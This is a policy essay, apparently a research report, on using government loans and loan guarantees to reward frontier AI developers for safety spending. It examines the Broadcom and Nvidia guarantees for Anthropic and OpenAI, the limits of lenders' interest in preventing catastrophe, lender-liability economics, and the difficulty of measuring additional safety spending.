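# Government-backed credit as an incentive for safety spending by frontier AI developers

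## Public credit and how AI developers borrow today

Public credit includes loans that governments make and private loans that they guarantee. US agencies use it to finance mines, chip factories, power plants and exports, where private lenders hold back because repayment is slow or uncertain.

A government could in principle offer the same help to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It could give better terms to those that spend more on safety. Safety spending covers testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them against theft and sabotage, and research into keeping their behaviour under control. No government appears to run such a programme. But the developers depend heavily on outside capital, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each secured computing capacity because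 a chip company agreed to back their payments.

### One loan from start to finish

Suppose a company borrows $100 million from a bank for five years, at 8 percent interest, to build a data centre. It pays $8 million in interest each year and repays the $100 million at the end. The length of the loan, here five years, is called its tenor. The contract also contains covenants, which are promises about the company's conduct. In this case, the company promises to insure the building, send the bank its accounts every quarter and take on no more debt than the two sides have agreed. If it breaks a covenant, the bank can use the remedies set out in the contract, which often include demanding immediate repayment of the whole loan.

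In the third year the company defaults, meaning it stops paying. The bank seizes the data centre and sells it for $60 million, losing $40 million on the loan. The bank charged 8 percent, rather than a rate closer to what the US government pays on its own debt, because it knew this might happen.

If the government guarantees the loan by promising to cover any loss, the bank faces little risk and lends at 5 percent. The government charges the company a guarantee fee of 1 percent a year on the guaranteed amount. The company then pays $6 million a year in interest and fees instead of $8 million. The government collects $1 million a year and carries the risk of the $40 million loss.

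Lenders measure small differences in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the government cut its fee from 100 basis points to 50, the company would save another $500,000 a year. The government could reserve that cut for companies that meet a safety standard. It could also write the standard into the contract as a covenant, so a company that fell short would face a penalty rather than miss a discount.

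### What the government must budget for

A government pays nothing on the day it signs a guarantee, which makes guarantees tempting. The US Federal Credit Reform Act removes much of the temptation. As Frost and Whitney explain in *Government Lending 2.0*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Act requires an agency to budget for the cost it expects not to recover. The agency estimates this cost, which budget officials call the credit subsidy cost, from the projected payments, the chance of default, what it could recover after a default, the fees and the other terms of the deal.

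That estimate covers only expected credit losses. Frost and Whitney, writing about minerals and supply chains, complain that the benefits of a strategic loan spread across the government while the lending agency alone bears the exposure, the budget cost and the blame for a default. Lending officials have reason to be careful, because politicians still bring up Solyndra, the solar manufacturer that failed after the Obama administration had backed it, and the Export-Import Bank's loans to Enron-led projects in the 1990s.

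The same split would hamper a safety programme. The lending agency's budget would show a fee discount for a safer developer as lost income, but it would show the benefit of helping to prevent an accident only if the accident would have stopped the developer from repaying.

Frost and Whitney suggest that whoever wants the policy benefit should help pay for it. They imagine a $100 million loan to a rare-earths mine in Namibia, for which insurance against default costs 500 basis points, or about $5 million a year. The policy office that wants the mine can then decide whether a non-Chinese supply is worth that much and, where the law allows, contribute from its own budget. For AI, a body with a safety mandate would pay the lending agency for the discount on a developer's loan. This arrangement needs a market price for the risk, however, and Frost and Whitney concede that many strategic sectors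 have none.

Several US government bodies already have legal powers to lend. Frost and Whitney name the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Defense, which between them have used or launched financing tools for critical minerals, semiconductors, energy infrastructure and advanced manufacturing. Because these tools cover semiconductors and energy, public credit can already reach AI developers' suppliers more easily than the developers themselves.

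### Three ways to borrow

The largest technology companies borrow in their own names. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, reports in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued about $120 billion of corporate bonds in 2025, compared with an average of about $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. They passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. Hepp does not think these companies are in financial difficulty. Alphabet and Meta both train frontier models, and since investors already lend to them cheaply, a government guarantee would save them little.

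OpenAI and Anthropic have no profits and little record as borrowers (Hoffman, 2026, *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*). OpenAI also lacks an investment-grade rating, which cautious lenders such as insurers take as a sign that default is unlikely. So another company often borrows instead. Financiers set up a special-purpose company, which exists only to own particular assets and owe the debts on them. It buys the chips, or a property developer builds the data centre, and the AI company pays rent. The debt stays off the AI company's books, and the lenders have a claim on the rent and the equipment.

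Hepp estimates project and data-centre finance at about $250 billion and private credit to AI infrastructure at about $200 billion, though he says the private-credit figure is his own estimate, not an observed total. Specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion more against chips and other assets. These sums cover the whole AI build-out, and the frontier developers' own use is only part of it.

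AI chips are poor collateral for a loan because manufacturers release faster ones every two or three years and nobody yet knows how much used chips will sell for. Lenders who doubt both the tenant's ability to pay and the value of the collateral want a guarantee from a financially stronger party.

### Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed a financing of about $35 billion to buy Google's custom AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Apollo (2026) confirmed the size of the deal and said it would pay for more than a gigawatt of computing capacity to train and run models. The reported interest rates come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, whose story Communications Today carried as *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*. Quartz (2026) took the same rates from the Bloomberg report, so it does not independently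 confirm them.

| Notes | Amount | Interest | Backed by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The notes total $34.5 billion, a figure usually rounded up. Apollo's structured-finance unit invested another $800 million as equity and so in effect owns the special-purpose company. Anthropic pays rent to that company, which uses the rent to pay the noteholders. If Anthropic misses its payments for a certain period, the company sells the chips. If the sale brings in too little, Broadcom, which helps Google develop the chips, pays the holders of the A1 and A2 notes whatever they are still owed.

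Broadcom described what is evidently the same arrangement in its quarterly report, without naming the customer. It dated the agreement to June 8 and put its maximum exposure at $29 billion, on five-year leases. The exposure grows as the equipment goes into service and shrinks as the customer pays. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can reduce what it owes by taking over the lease or having the equipment sold.

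One estimate of the guarantee's value is the gap between the A2 and B notes, which is 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. That is probably too high, because the B notes are also junior, so their holders get paid after the others and would have wanted a higher rate even without Broadcom's guarantee. The reports don't give any fee that Broadcom charges, so Anthropic's net saving is unknown. By comparison, a public programme that cut the rate on the $30 billion of backed notes by 50 basis points would save $150 million a year, which is enough for a finance director to notice.

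Government-backed credit may not be enough to make a developer accept conditions it dislikes. According to Communications Today, Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors at a valuation of $965 billion. A company that can sell shares on those terms can raise money without accepting the government's conditions.

### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI

Two figures circulate for Nvidia's support of OpenAI, $250 billion and $105 billion, but only the smaller one comes from a signed contract. In July 2026, Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia was weighing a $250 billion guarantee for a data centre in southern Ohio. The next day some commentators, including Hoffman, wrote about the guarantee as though it were settled. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that by August 14 the Wall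 Street Journal was giving a figure of "less than $120 billion", and that the contract the companies signed on August 17 capped Nvidia's payments at $105 billion.

It is unclear why the figure fell. The market reaction may be one reason, since Nvidia's shares had dropped about 4.5 percent on the July report as investors worried about a chip maker financing its own customers. The guarantee's scope may also have narrowed. The signed version covers the first 4.25 gigawatts of a campus that could reach 8, and the July plan may have covered all of it. Nvidia and OpenAI did not respond to Hong's questions.

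The $105 billion is the most that Nvidia might one day owe under the guarantee. SB Energy, which SoftBank backs, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reported a ten-year lease, but NVIDIA (2026), a party to the deal, gave the term as twenty years. Avcioglu's *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (2026) describes the terms that Nvidia disclosed to the US securities regulator. The guarantee sets a minimum value for each lease. If OpenAI fails to pay, because of insolvency or for any other reason, SB Energy finds another tenant or sells the site, and Nvidia covers the difference between the minimum and what SB Energy recovers. Nvidia can also take over the lease. OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays out, but that promise has limited value if OpenAI is insolvent.

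Most of the borrowing is still to come. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, Reuters) reported that the backers had not yet set the amount of equity and that the debt would probably include project loans and perhaps bonds. The first 800 megawatts of capacity should open in 2028, and each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins.

The deal also comes closest so far to a precedent for offering credit support in exchange for conduct. Nvidia will be the site's exclusive chip supplier, and OpenAI will fill the first 4.25 gigawatts with Nvidia's equipment, subject to limited exceptions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects the initial capacity to bring in as much as $200 billion of revenue. Nvidia is therefore using its credit standing to secure a customer's behaviour over many years. A government could ask for different behaviour in return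 for its support. But it would compete with suppliers who ask only that the developer buy their chips, which the developer was likely to do anyway. The developer may well prefer such a supplier to a public lender that wants to inspect its safety work.

Nvidia's influence over OpenAI can also end. Its obligations last until the twentieth anniversary of each lease at the latest, and they end earlier if OpenAI reaches "a satisfactory credit rating", according to the filing quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026). A public guarantor would face the same difficulty, because a developer needs a guarantee less as its finances improve.

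In both deals, the AI developer is not the main borrower. A special-purpose company owes the money in Anthropic's case, and SB Energy will owe most of it in OpenAI's. A safety covenant in the loan contract would therefore bind a company that owns chips or buildings and trains no models. To bind the developer, the government would need either a promise from the developer itself, such as OpenAI's agreement to reimburse Nvidia, or a clause in the lease.

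One argument for a public guarantor over a private one is that the US government's ability to pay does not depend on demand for AI chips, so its guarantee would hold up better in a crash. Hepp observes that Broadcom's promise is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it. If several AI companies stopped paying at once, used chips would flood the market just as Broadcom's own sales collapsed. He compares Broadcom's position to that of the bond insurers before the 2008 financial crisis. Nvidia has the same problem. But under a government guarantee the public would bear the loss, and politicians had already fought over that prospect before either company signed.

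### The argument over a federal backstop

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a Wall Street Journal event that she expected the federal government to provide a "backstop" for the financing of the company's data centres. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly", according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* In a podcast released the same day, Sam Altman, the chief executive, predicted that the government would end up as "the insurer of last resort". If lenders come to believe that, they may lend cheaply to OpenAI without a formal guarantee, which would leave the government nothing to bargain with.

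Both executives immediately backed away from the idea. Friar wrote that the word "backstop" had muddied her point that industry and government both had a role in building industrial capacity. Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for semiconductor factories in the United States. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and offered instead to make permitting and power generation easier.

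Altman's account matches part of what OpenAI had already asked for in writing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit* describes a filing that the company sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2025. OpenAI recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees so that manufacturers could make enough of the critical components, and it requested no direct subsidy for itself. But it also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI servers, AI data centres and grid equipment, arguing that this would lower the cost of capital for AI infrastructure. Because OpenAI rents data centres on a vast scale, help for those who build them would reach it through lower rent. The distinction between supporting its suppliers and supporting OpenAI is therefore less clear than Altman made it sound.

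Federal help for the Ohio campus has since stayed fairly close to what Sacks offered. The guarantee is private, but the site includes federal land where the government once enriched uranium, and the Departments of Commerce and Energy are both involved. Universal Asset Owners, citing an Energy Department fact sheet, put Japanese funding for the power plants at $33.3 billion, under a US-Japanese trade and investment agreement. This public support is substantial even without a federal guarantee, and it came with promises. NVIDIA's announcement included at least $4.2 billion for the regional grid, measures to protect electricity customers and an $80 million fund for the local community, but no promise about the safety of the models that OpenAI will train or run there.

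### Proposals for conditions on public support

Supporters of attaching conditions to public money for AI have quite different aims. In *Condition Future Federal Investment in AI on Guarantees for the Public*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls on Congress to attach enforceable conditions to all federal investment in AI firms, so that any taxpayer support benefits the public. ("Guarantees" here means assurances to the public, not loan guarantees.) The proposal aims at public benefit in general, and the safety of frontier models would be at most one part of that.

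The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that favours faster building, came closer to a credit programme with security conditions. In its 2025 submission to the White House's consultation on an AI Action Plan, IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits, clear bottlenecks in equipment supply and help finance new power plants. Two of the legal powers IFP cites involve lending: the Energy Department's loan authority under Section 1706 of the Energy Policy Act, which could help convert sites such as retired coal plants, and the lending authority in Title III of the Defense Production Act.

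In return, AI and computing firms would have to commit to security strong enough to resist a hostile state. IFP would start from existing federal standards, including the Defense Department's top level of cybersecurity certification for contractors and the strictest tier of the government's rules for cloud services. It admits that these standards do not fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wants the government to help companies directly with security design, staff screening, monitoring and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in.

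IFP makes the best short case for the whole approach. Developers are racing each other, and one that spends enough to keep out state-backed hackers may fall behind rivals that do not. Making federal help conditional on good security changes that incentive, because the secure developer gets its power and permits sooner. The argument would also apply to other safety spending that slows a developer down, provided someone can check the work as readily as an auditor checks a security standard. IFP's own conditions cover only theft and sabotage, so a company could meet all of them and still release a model it had barely tested.

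IFP's scheme, like the private deals, separates the borrower from the developer. The loans would mostly go to whoever builds the power plants, while the security duties would fall on the AI companies that use the electricity. The help is also all or nothing, so a firm that meets the standard has no financial reason to exceed it. A guarantee fee could provide one, because a lender can adjust it by a few basis points each year as a developer's safety work improves or slips.

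## What lenders price and what falls outside the loan

Before a government pays a developer to be safer, it needs to know how much safety lenders already reward. Lenders reward some, because an accident can stop a developer from repaying. In National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026), the law firm Goulston & Storrs tells lenders that AI can directly affect whether a borrower can repay, and suggests covenants on AI governance and reports of serious model failures. The advice applies to any company that depends heavily on AI. The firm doubts that such clauses will become standard soon.

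A lender's stake in safety has limits, though. In the earlier example of a $100 million loan at 8 percent, the bank receives no more than $8 million a year and its money back, however well the developer does. If the developer causes damage, the bank can lose at most the loan and the unpaid interest, and it has no stake once the loan is repaid.

Because the bank's return is fixed, it is more cautious than a shareholder, who collects the profits if a risky release succeeds. The bank and the public both want the developer to avoid bankruptcy, but the bank gains nothing from preventing an accident that happens after repayment. It also loses the same amount whether a bankrupting accident costs the public $1 billion or $100 billion. A longer loan would give the bank a stake in later accidents, but still not in the full harm, because under limited liability victims can generally claim only the company's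 assets, not those of its shareholders or lenders.

### A three-year lender and a ten-year lender

Suppose a developer can do safety work that makes a bankrupting accident less likely. In years 1 to 3, while its models are fairly weak, the work cuts the yearly chance of such an accident from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. In years 4 to 10, when its models are more powerful, it cuts the yearly chance from 3 to 1 percent. The developer repays the principal only at the end of the loan, and the bank loses 60 percent of it in a default. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores discounting.

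The developer has about an 80.3 percent chance (0.998³ × 0.97⁷) of getting through all ten years without the safety work, and about a 92.9 percent chance (0.999³ × 0.99⁷) with it.

| | Three-year loan | Ten-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default without the work | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Chance of default with the work | 0.3% | 7.1% |
| Expected loss avoided on $100 million | $0.18 million | $7.6 million |
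| Value to the lender per year | 6 basis points | 76 basis points |

If the work costs $300,000 a year, a three-year lender that passed on its whole gain would cut the developer's interest bill by $60,000, a fifth of the cost. A ten-year lender could cut the bill by $760,000, which is more than the work costs.

A good objection to this argument is that a developer that borrows for three years often plans to borrow again. A bank lending for years 4 to 6 would value the same safety work at about 115 basis points a year, so a far-sighted developer would keep up the work to borrow more cheaply later. This incentive works only if the later bank can tell a careful developer from a careless one and the developer still needs loans by then. Managers who expect to be rich by year 4, or who fear running out of cash before then, will give the later saving little weight.

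### How long AI loans last

No comprehensive figures on the length of AI loans appear to exist, but individual deals give some idea. Hepp says in Chicago Booth that project and data-centre loans run for much shorter periods than the bonds of the largest technology companies. The chip leases that Broadcom backs last five years. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy the unsold capacity of CoreWeave, a specialist computing company, until early 2032, a little over six years. Accounts differ on whether the Ohio leases run for ten or twenty years. Lenders probably want repayment sooner on chips than on buildings, because chips lose value quickly.

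In the example above, a five-year lender would value the safety work at about 50 basis points a year, because the loan covers two of the dangerous years. If the dangerous years began in year 6, the same lender would value it at 6 basis points a year. Whether the loan's length is a serious problem therefore depends on when a developer's models become capable of causing a bankrupting accident. A five-year loan is less of a problem if that happens within a few years than if it happens in the late 2030s.

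The stated length of a deal can also overstate how long a lender stays exposed. Broadcom's exposure shrinks as its customer pays, so little of the original sum remains at risk by the last year. Hepp adds that a ten-year contract gives little protection if the customer can cancel after 90 days. A lender that relies on such a contract may have a ten-year loan but a much less certain source of repayment.

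### Sea-level rise and long bonds

Economists have tested whether investors charge more for slow risks when they lend for longer. Most of the useful evidence comes from municipal bonds, which US counties, cities and school districts sell. These borrowers can't move away from a rising sea, and their bonds have many different repayment periods.

In *An inconvenient cost*, Painter (2020) found that counties likely to be affected by climate change paid higher underwriting fees and initial yields on long-term bonds than counties unlikely to be affected. There was no such difference for short-term bonds. Issuers with weaker credit ratings accounted for most of the gap, which grew after the 2006 release of the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change.

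The lender-horizon argument predicts that pattern, but the size of the effect is in dispute. *Sea Level Rise Exposure and Municipal Bond Yields* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022) gives Painter's estimate as 23.4 extra basis points on long bonds for each 1 percent increase in flood risk, which Painter measured as the yearly loss of economic output from 40 centimetres of sea-level rise. In the paper's own model, a premium that large would imply a fall of about 25 percent in the present value of the money backing the bonds, far more than the flood measure implied.

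When they reran the analysis on Painter's sample, the effect was largest in 2009, then shrank and lost statistical significance after the recession. The areas Painter classed as exposed may simply have suffered more in the financial crisis. His measure also covered only 17 large metropolitan areas and gave inland towns the same score as nearby coastal ones.

Their own study used school district bonds, which local property taxes commonly support. It compared districts in the same county whose bonds traded in the same period, holding current flood risk fixed. The districts differed in the share of homes that six feet of sea-level rise would reach. In 2015, a share about ten percentage points higher was associated with a yield 5.3 basis points higher (95 percent confidence interval, 2.7 to 7.9). The premium became statistically significant only in 2013, after scientists had raised their worst-case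 projections. It was larger for longer-term bonds, even among bonds from the same district.

Tim Johnson and co-authors found that communities especially exposed to heat stress also pay more to borrow, according to Brookings' *Quantifying climate change risks to the cost of municipal borrowing*.

Investors seem to charge for slow risks, mainly on long loans, but they don't charge much. On the $30 billion of Anthropic's notes that Broadcom backs, 5.3 basis points would come to about $16 million a year. Investors in school bonds can also look up which homes lie below six feet, while investors in AI have no comparable way to tell which developer is likely to cause a disaster in 2034. AI investors may therefore charge every developer the same premium for an unknown risk, or charge no premium at all.

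Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that disagreement among sea-level projections predicted the bond premium better than the middle projection did, which suggests that investors charge for uncertainty. A developer that let outsiders test its models might therefore borrow more cheaply even before making them any safer, though it might pay more if the tests found something alarming.

### What interest rates say about AI

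*Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, argues more broadly that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise if people expected AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. People who expected to be much richer in twenty years would have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar would matter less to them then, and so would people who expected to die. Borrowers would then have to offer higher real rates to attract money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore read modest long-term real rates as a sign that investors expect neither outcome soon.

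Critics can dispute each step. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. Government deficits, ageing populations and central banks also move long-term rates and could hide the effect of AI. Investors may not have thought hard about extinction, and it is awkward to trade on. A person who expects the world to end can borrow now and spend the money, but has to pay interest until then and can never collect winnings from those who disagreed.

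Even if the argument is right, it would not help a safer developer, because a higher real rate raises borrowing costs for everyone, including companies unrelated to AI. The real rate could reflect the danger from AI perfectly and still give no developer a reason to reduce that danger. Borrowing costs give developers a reason only if safer developers can borrow at lower rates than their rivals.

### Harm larger than the company

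Even a lender whose loan ran for fifty years would ignore most of the harm from a very large disaster. This stems from what economists call the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of harm, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that society would be better off without, and spend too little on running it safely.

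In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), and an accident causes harm L. Each extra dollar of care lowers the chance of an accident, but by less than the one before. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

Suppose a company is liable for any harm it causes, but its assets, y, are smaller than the harm, L. It can lose no more than y, so if it is risk-neutral, it chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize x + p(x)y, where p(x) is the probability of harm. It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough, it takes none.

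Suppose $10 million of testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing saves society $100 million in expected harm. A company with $500 million of assets saves only $5 million, so it skips the testing.

Shavell found a milder problem under negligence law, where a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. Avoiding all liability can be reason enough for a company to take proper care even when its assets fall somewhat short of the possible harm, but a company with too few assets will still act negligently. Laws can also require companies to hold minimum assets or insurance, although Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may keep companies with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

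*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage, and with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Investors valued Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, at $965 billion, so on paper it could pay for Katrina several times over but not for a pandemic. The valuation overstates its ability to pay for either, because the shares of a company that had just caused a disaster would be worth much less.

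In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) agrees that for rich companies the problem matters only in large catastrophes. Trout has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for a company that insures AI, but his evidence comes from studies of environmental liability, which strongly support Shavell's theory. In *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, Boyer and Laffont (1995) mention one of those studies, by Ringleb and Wiggins, which found that tougher liability laws in the 1970s led to many more small companies, which have less to lose, in hazardous industries.

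Trout also reports a complication that the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out. The money a nearly insolvent company spends on safety might otherwise have gone to accident victims, so safety is in effect cheaper for the company. In theory, it could even take too much care. But the effect fades when accidents are unlikely, so it gives little reason to expect such companies to guard against rare catastrophes.

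The bank has even less to lose from an accident than the developer does. Suppose an accident in the ten-year example did $10 billion of harm. The safety work lowers the chance of that accident by 12.6 percentage points over the ten years, which is worth about $1.26 billion to the public but only $7.6 million to the bank, or 0.6 percent as much. A longer loan would not change that share, because the bank would still lose only $60 million per accident.

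The bank also has no financial interest in limiting harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt the developer. If the developer would fail either way, a shutdown procedure that cut the damage from $10 billion to $2 billion would save the public $8 billion and the bank nothing. Credit terms based on the lender's expected loss will undervalue this kind of safety work, even on a very long loan.

### Making lenders pay for a borrower's harm

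One response is to make lenders pay when a bankrupt borrower cannot. Courts and economists have debated this for decades in toxic waste cases, and their debate is useful for understanding how credit terms affect the care a borrower takes.

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that making lenders liable for their borrowers' accidents can lead to more accidents, even though one might expect liable lenders to insist on safer borrowers. To see how, suppose a project earns $100 million if there is no accident. Its owner owes the lender $60 million and keeps $40 million. An accident would bankrupt the project and leave the owner with nothing, so avoiding one is worth $40 million to the owner.

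Now a law makes the lender compensate victims, so the lender raises the repayment to $75 million to cover the expected cost. Avoiding an accident is then worth only $25 million to the owner, who takes less care. Pitchford concluded that the best rule makes lenders liable for part of the harm or requires owners to put a minimum amount of their own money into the company.

Boyer and Laffont object that Pitchford treats the owner's wealth as given. They argue that the conflict would disappear if a lender could find an owner rich enough to pay for an accident. In their own model, a lender that can observe both the borrower's profits and its safety work should bear full liability. If the lender can't observe profits, full liability makes it lend too little, and partial liability works better.

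Other economists questioned the assumption that lenders compete away all their profits. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon 2021) reviews several models in which a lender with strong bargaining power responds to liability by charging the borrower less when no accident happens, which leads the borrower to take more care. Lewis and Sappington added that a lender can learn from minor accidents, punishing the borrower after a small spill and rewarding it when none occurs.

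That scheme works if the borrower can't hide small spills and if the same effort prevents both small and large ones. The second condition may not hold for AI. A developer could stop its chatbot from leaking customers' data without making it harder for a foreign intelligence service to steal the model. Replying to critics in a paper also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (2001) accepted that lenders' bargaining power and wealth reduce the perverse effect.

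Bellon then tested the theories on real factories. In 1990 the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia ruled that a secured lender could owe clean-up costs merely because it was able to influence how a borrower handled waste. Congress overrode that standard in 1996. Bellon compared factories in the three states with factories elsewhere, before and after the change.

Factories polluted more when their lenders became less liable. The revised version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), finds that the factories cut investment in pollution control by 14.7 percent, with only small effects on production and jobs. The 2021 draft reported a 36.64 percent fall in a related measure, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. This evidence suggests that making lenders liable for pollution reduced it, contrary to Pitchford's prediction.

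Two details in Bellon's draft matter for AI. Smokestack emissions, which the clean-up law did not cover, did not change, so the lenders seem to have cared only about the pollution that could cost them money. The effect was also stronger at heavily indebted companies, which could not easily replace their lenders. A developer that can sell shares as easily as Anthropic is in a much stronger position to do without a lender.

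The 2026 version also suggests that liable lenders may have watched borrowers more closely by making shorter loans. This complicates the case for long loans. A ten-year lender has a stake in more of the dangerous years, but a lender that decides every two years whether to renew can make demands more often. A public programme might combine a long guarantee with regular reviews.

If Pitchford is right that more expensive loans weaken an owner's reason to avoid accidents, cheaper loans should strengthen it, even with no safety conditions attached, because the owner would have more to lose. The effect would be tiny for a rich developer. A discount of 50 basis points on $30 billion would save Anthropic $1.5 billion over ten years, less than 0.2 percent of its valuation. So a government that wants more safety for its money has to tie the discount to safety work.

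### Full and partial guarantees

A full guarantee removes whatever reason a private lender had to monitor the developer, because the lender would lose nothing in a default and can save money by skipping inspections. The developer's owners still have a reason to be careful, because they lose their business if it fails.

Anthropic's chip financing already comes close to this. Most lenders hold notes that Hepp describes as a claim on Broadcom's promise, so they mainly worry about whether Broadcom can pay, and they charge little more than they would charge Broadcom.

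A partial guarantee leaves the bank with some of the loss from a default, and its terms affect how closely the bank monitors the borrower. The figures below use the ten-year loan of $100 million, on which a default costs $60 million.

| Guarantee | Bank's loss in a default | Value of the safety work to the bank per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | 76 basis points |
| Government pays losses above the first $20 million | $20 million | 25 basis points |
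| Government pays 80% of any loss | $12 million | 15 basis points |
| Full | $0 | 0 |

Suppose the developer will do the safety work only if the bank inspects it, and inspections cost $200,000 a year, or 20 basis points of the loan. The bank would pay for inspections if it bore the first $20 million of losses, but not if the government covered 80 percent of every loss. With the 80 percent guarantee on a three-year loan, the safety work would be worth about 1 basis point to the bank, far less than the inspections cost.

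Partial guarantees are of limited use as a safety incentive. They preserve the bank's interest in being repaid, which is different from an interest in preventing a catastrophe. The bank also charges a higher rate for the risk it keeps, so the developer saves less than under a full guarantee. A credit department that can judge a company's cash flow may have nobody who can judge whether its models are safe.

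The government takes on the risk that the bank gives up, so it also takes on the bank's reason to inspect the developer. Shavell's analysis of liability insurance suggests that the developer's level of care depends heavily on whether the government does inspect. In his model, a fully insured company takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe its precautions and adjust the premium, but insurance may make the company less careful if the insurer can't observe them. Shavell notes that it is easier to verify that a company has installed a safety device than to verify how well a nuclear utility trains its operators. Much of an AI developer's safety work is more like operator training, so it is probably hard to verify too.

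A public guarantor may also find it hard to be strict after something goes wrong. *Environmental Risks*, a theoretical study of banks that must pay for their borrowers' pollution, finds that such banks are more willing to refinance a company after an accident. A developer would know that a government that had guaranteed billions of dollars of its debt had a similar motive to keep it in business.

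## Deciding which safety spending to pay for

A government that ties a discount to safety work has to define the work. It could pay for inputs such as money, staff and computing power, or for practices such as tests, security controls and outside audits. It could also pay for results, such as models that are harder to misuse. Inputs are the easiest to count, and results are closest to what the public wants, but a developer can satisfy any of these definitions without becoming much safer.

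### Money and baselines

Suppose a developer spent $300 million on safety last year. The government then offers cheaper credit to developers that spend more, and this year the developer reports $350 million. At most $50 million of that is new spending.

Some of the increase may be existing work that the developer has relabelled as safety. If it moved a $30 million fraud-detection team into its safety division, its real safety spending rose by only $20 million. The developer might have spent some of that $20 million without the programme. If its managers had already planned to spend $315 million, the programme produced only $5 million of additional spending, meaning safety spending that would not have happened otherwise.

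An auditor can check the $350 million and might notice that a team had moved. But nobody outside the company can observe what it would have spent without the programme, so the government has to estimate this baseline. Last year's spending is the simplest baseline, but using it gives developers a reason to spend less before the programme starts, and each increase makes the next year's discount harder to earn. A rival's spending is harder for a developer to manipulate, but there are few frontier developers to compare it with, and they differ greatly in size.

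Fast growth makes last year's figure even less useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly computing costs quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion. A developer growing that fast could double its safety spending and be rewarded for it, even though safety's share of its budget had halved.

The government could avoid setting baselines by paying for all safety spending, old and new. The table compares two formulas that would each give the developer $35 million for reporting $350 million of safety spending.

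| | 10% of all safety spending | 70% of spending above $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | $35 million | $35 million |
| Reward for spending another $1 million | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Reward for relabelling $30 million of old work | $3 million | $21 million |

Paying only for increases in safety spending makes each new dollar earn seven times as much, but it does the same for each dollar of other spending relabelled as safety. It therefore makes sense only if auditors can catch most of the relabelling. It also disadvantages careful developers. A developer already spending $350 million would earn nothing for that spending, while a rival that went from $100 million to $150 million would collect $35 million if measured against its own baseline.

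*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues for public rewards for AI safety, including tax credits, and considers this kind of relabelling the most serious objection to subsidising safety research. Arbel doubts that companies would go to much trouble over it, because they already have every incentive to invest in capabilities and an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would risk their reputations. But a manager can relabel a project just by changing its category in the accounts, and the company can keep the discount.

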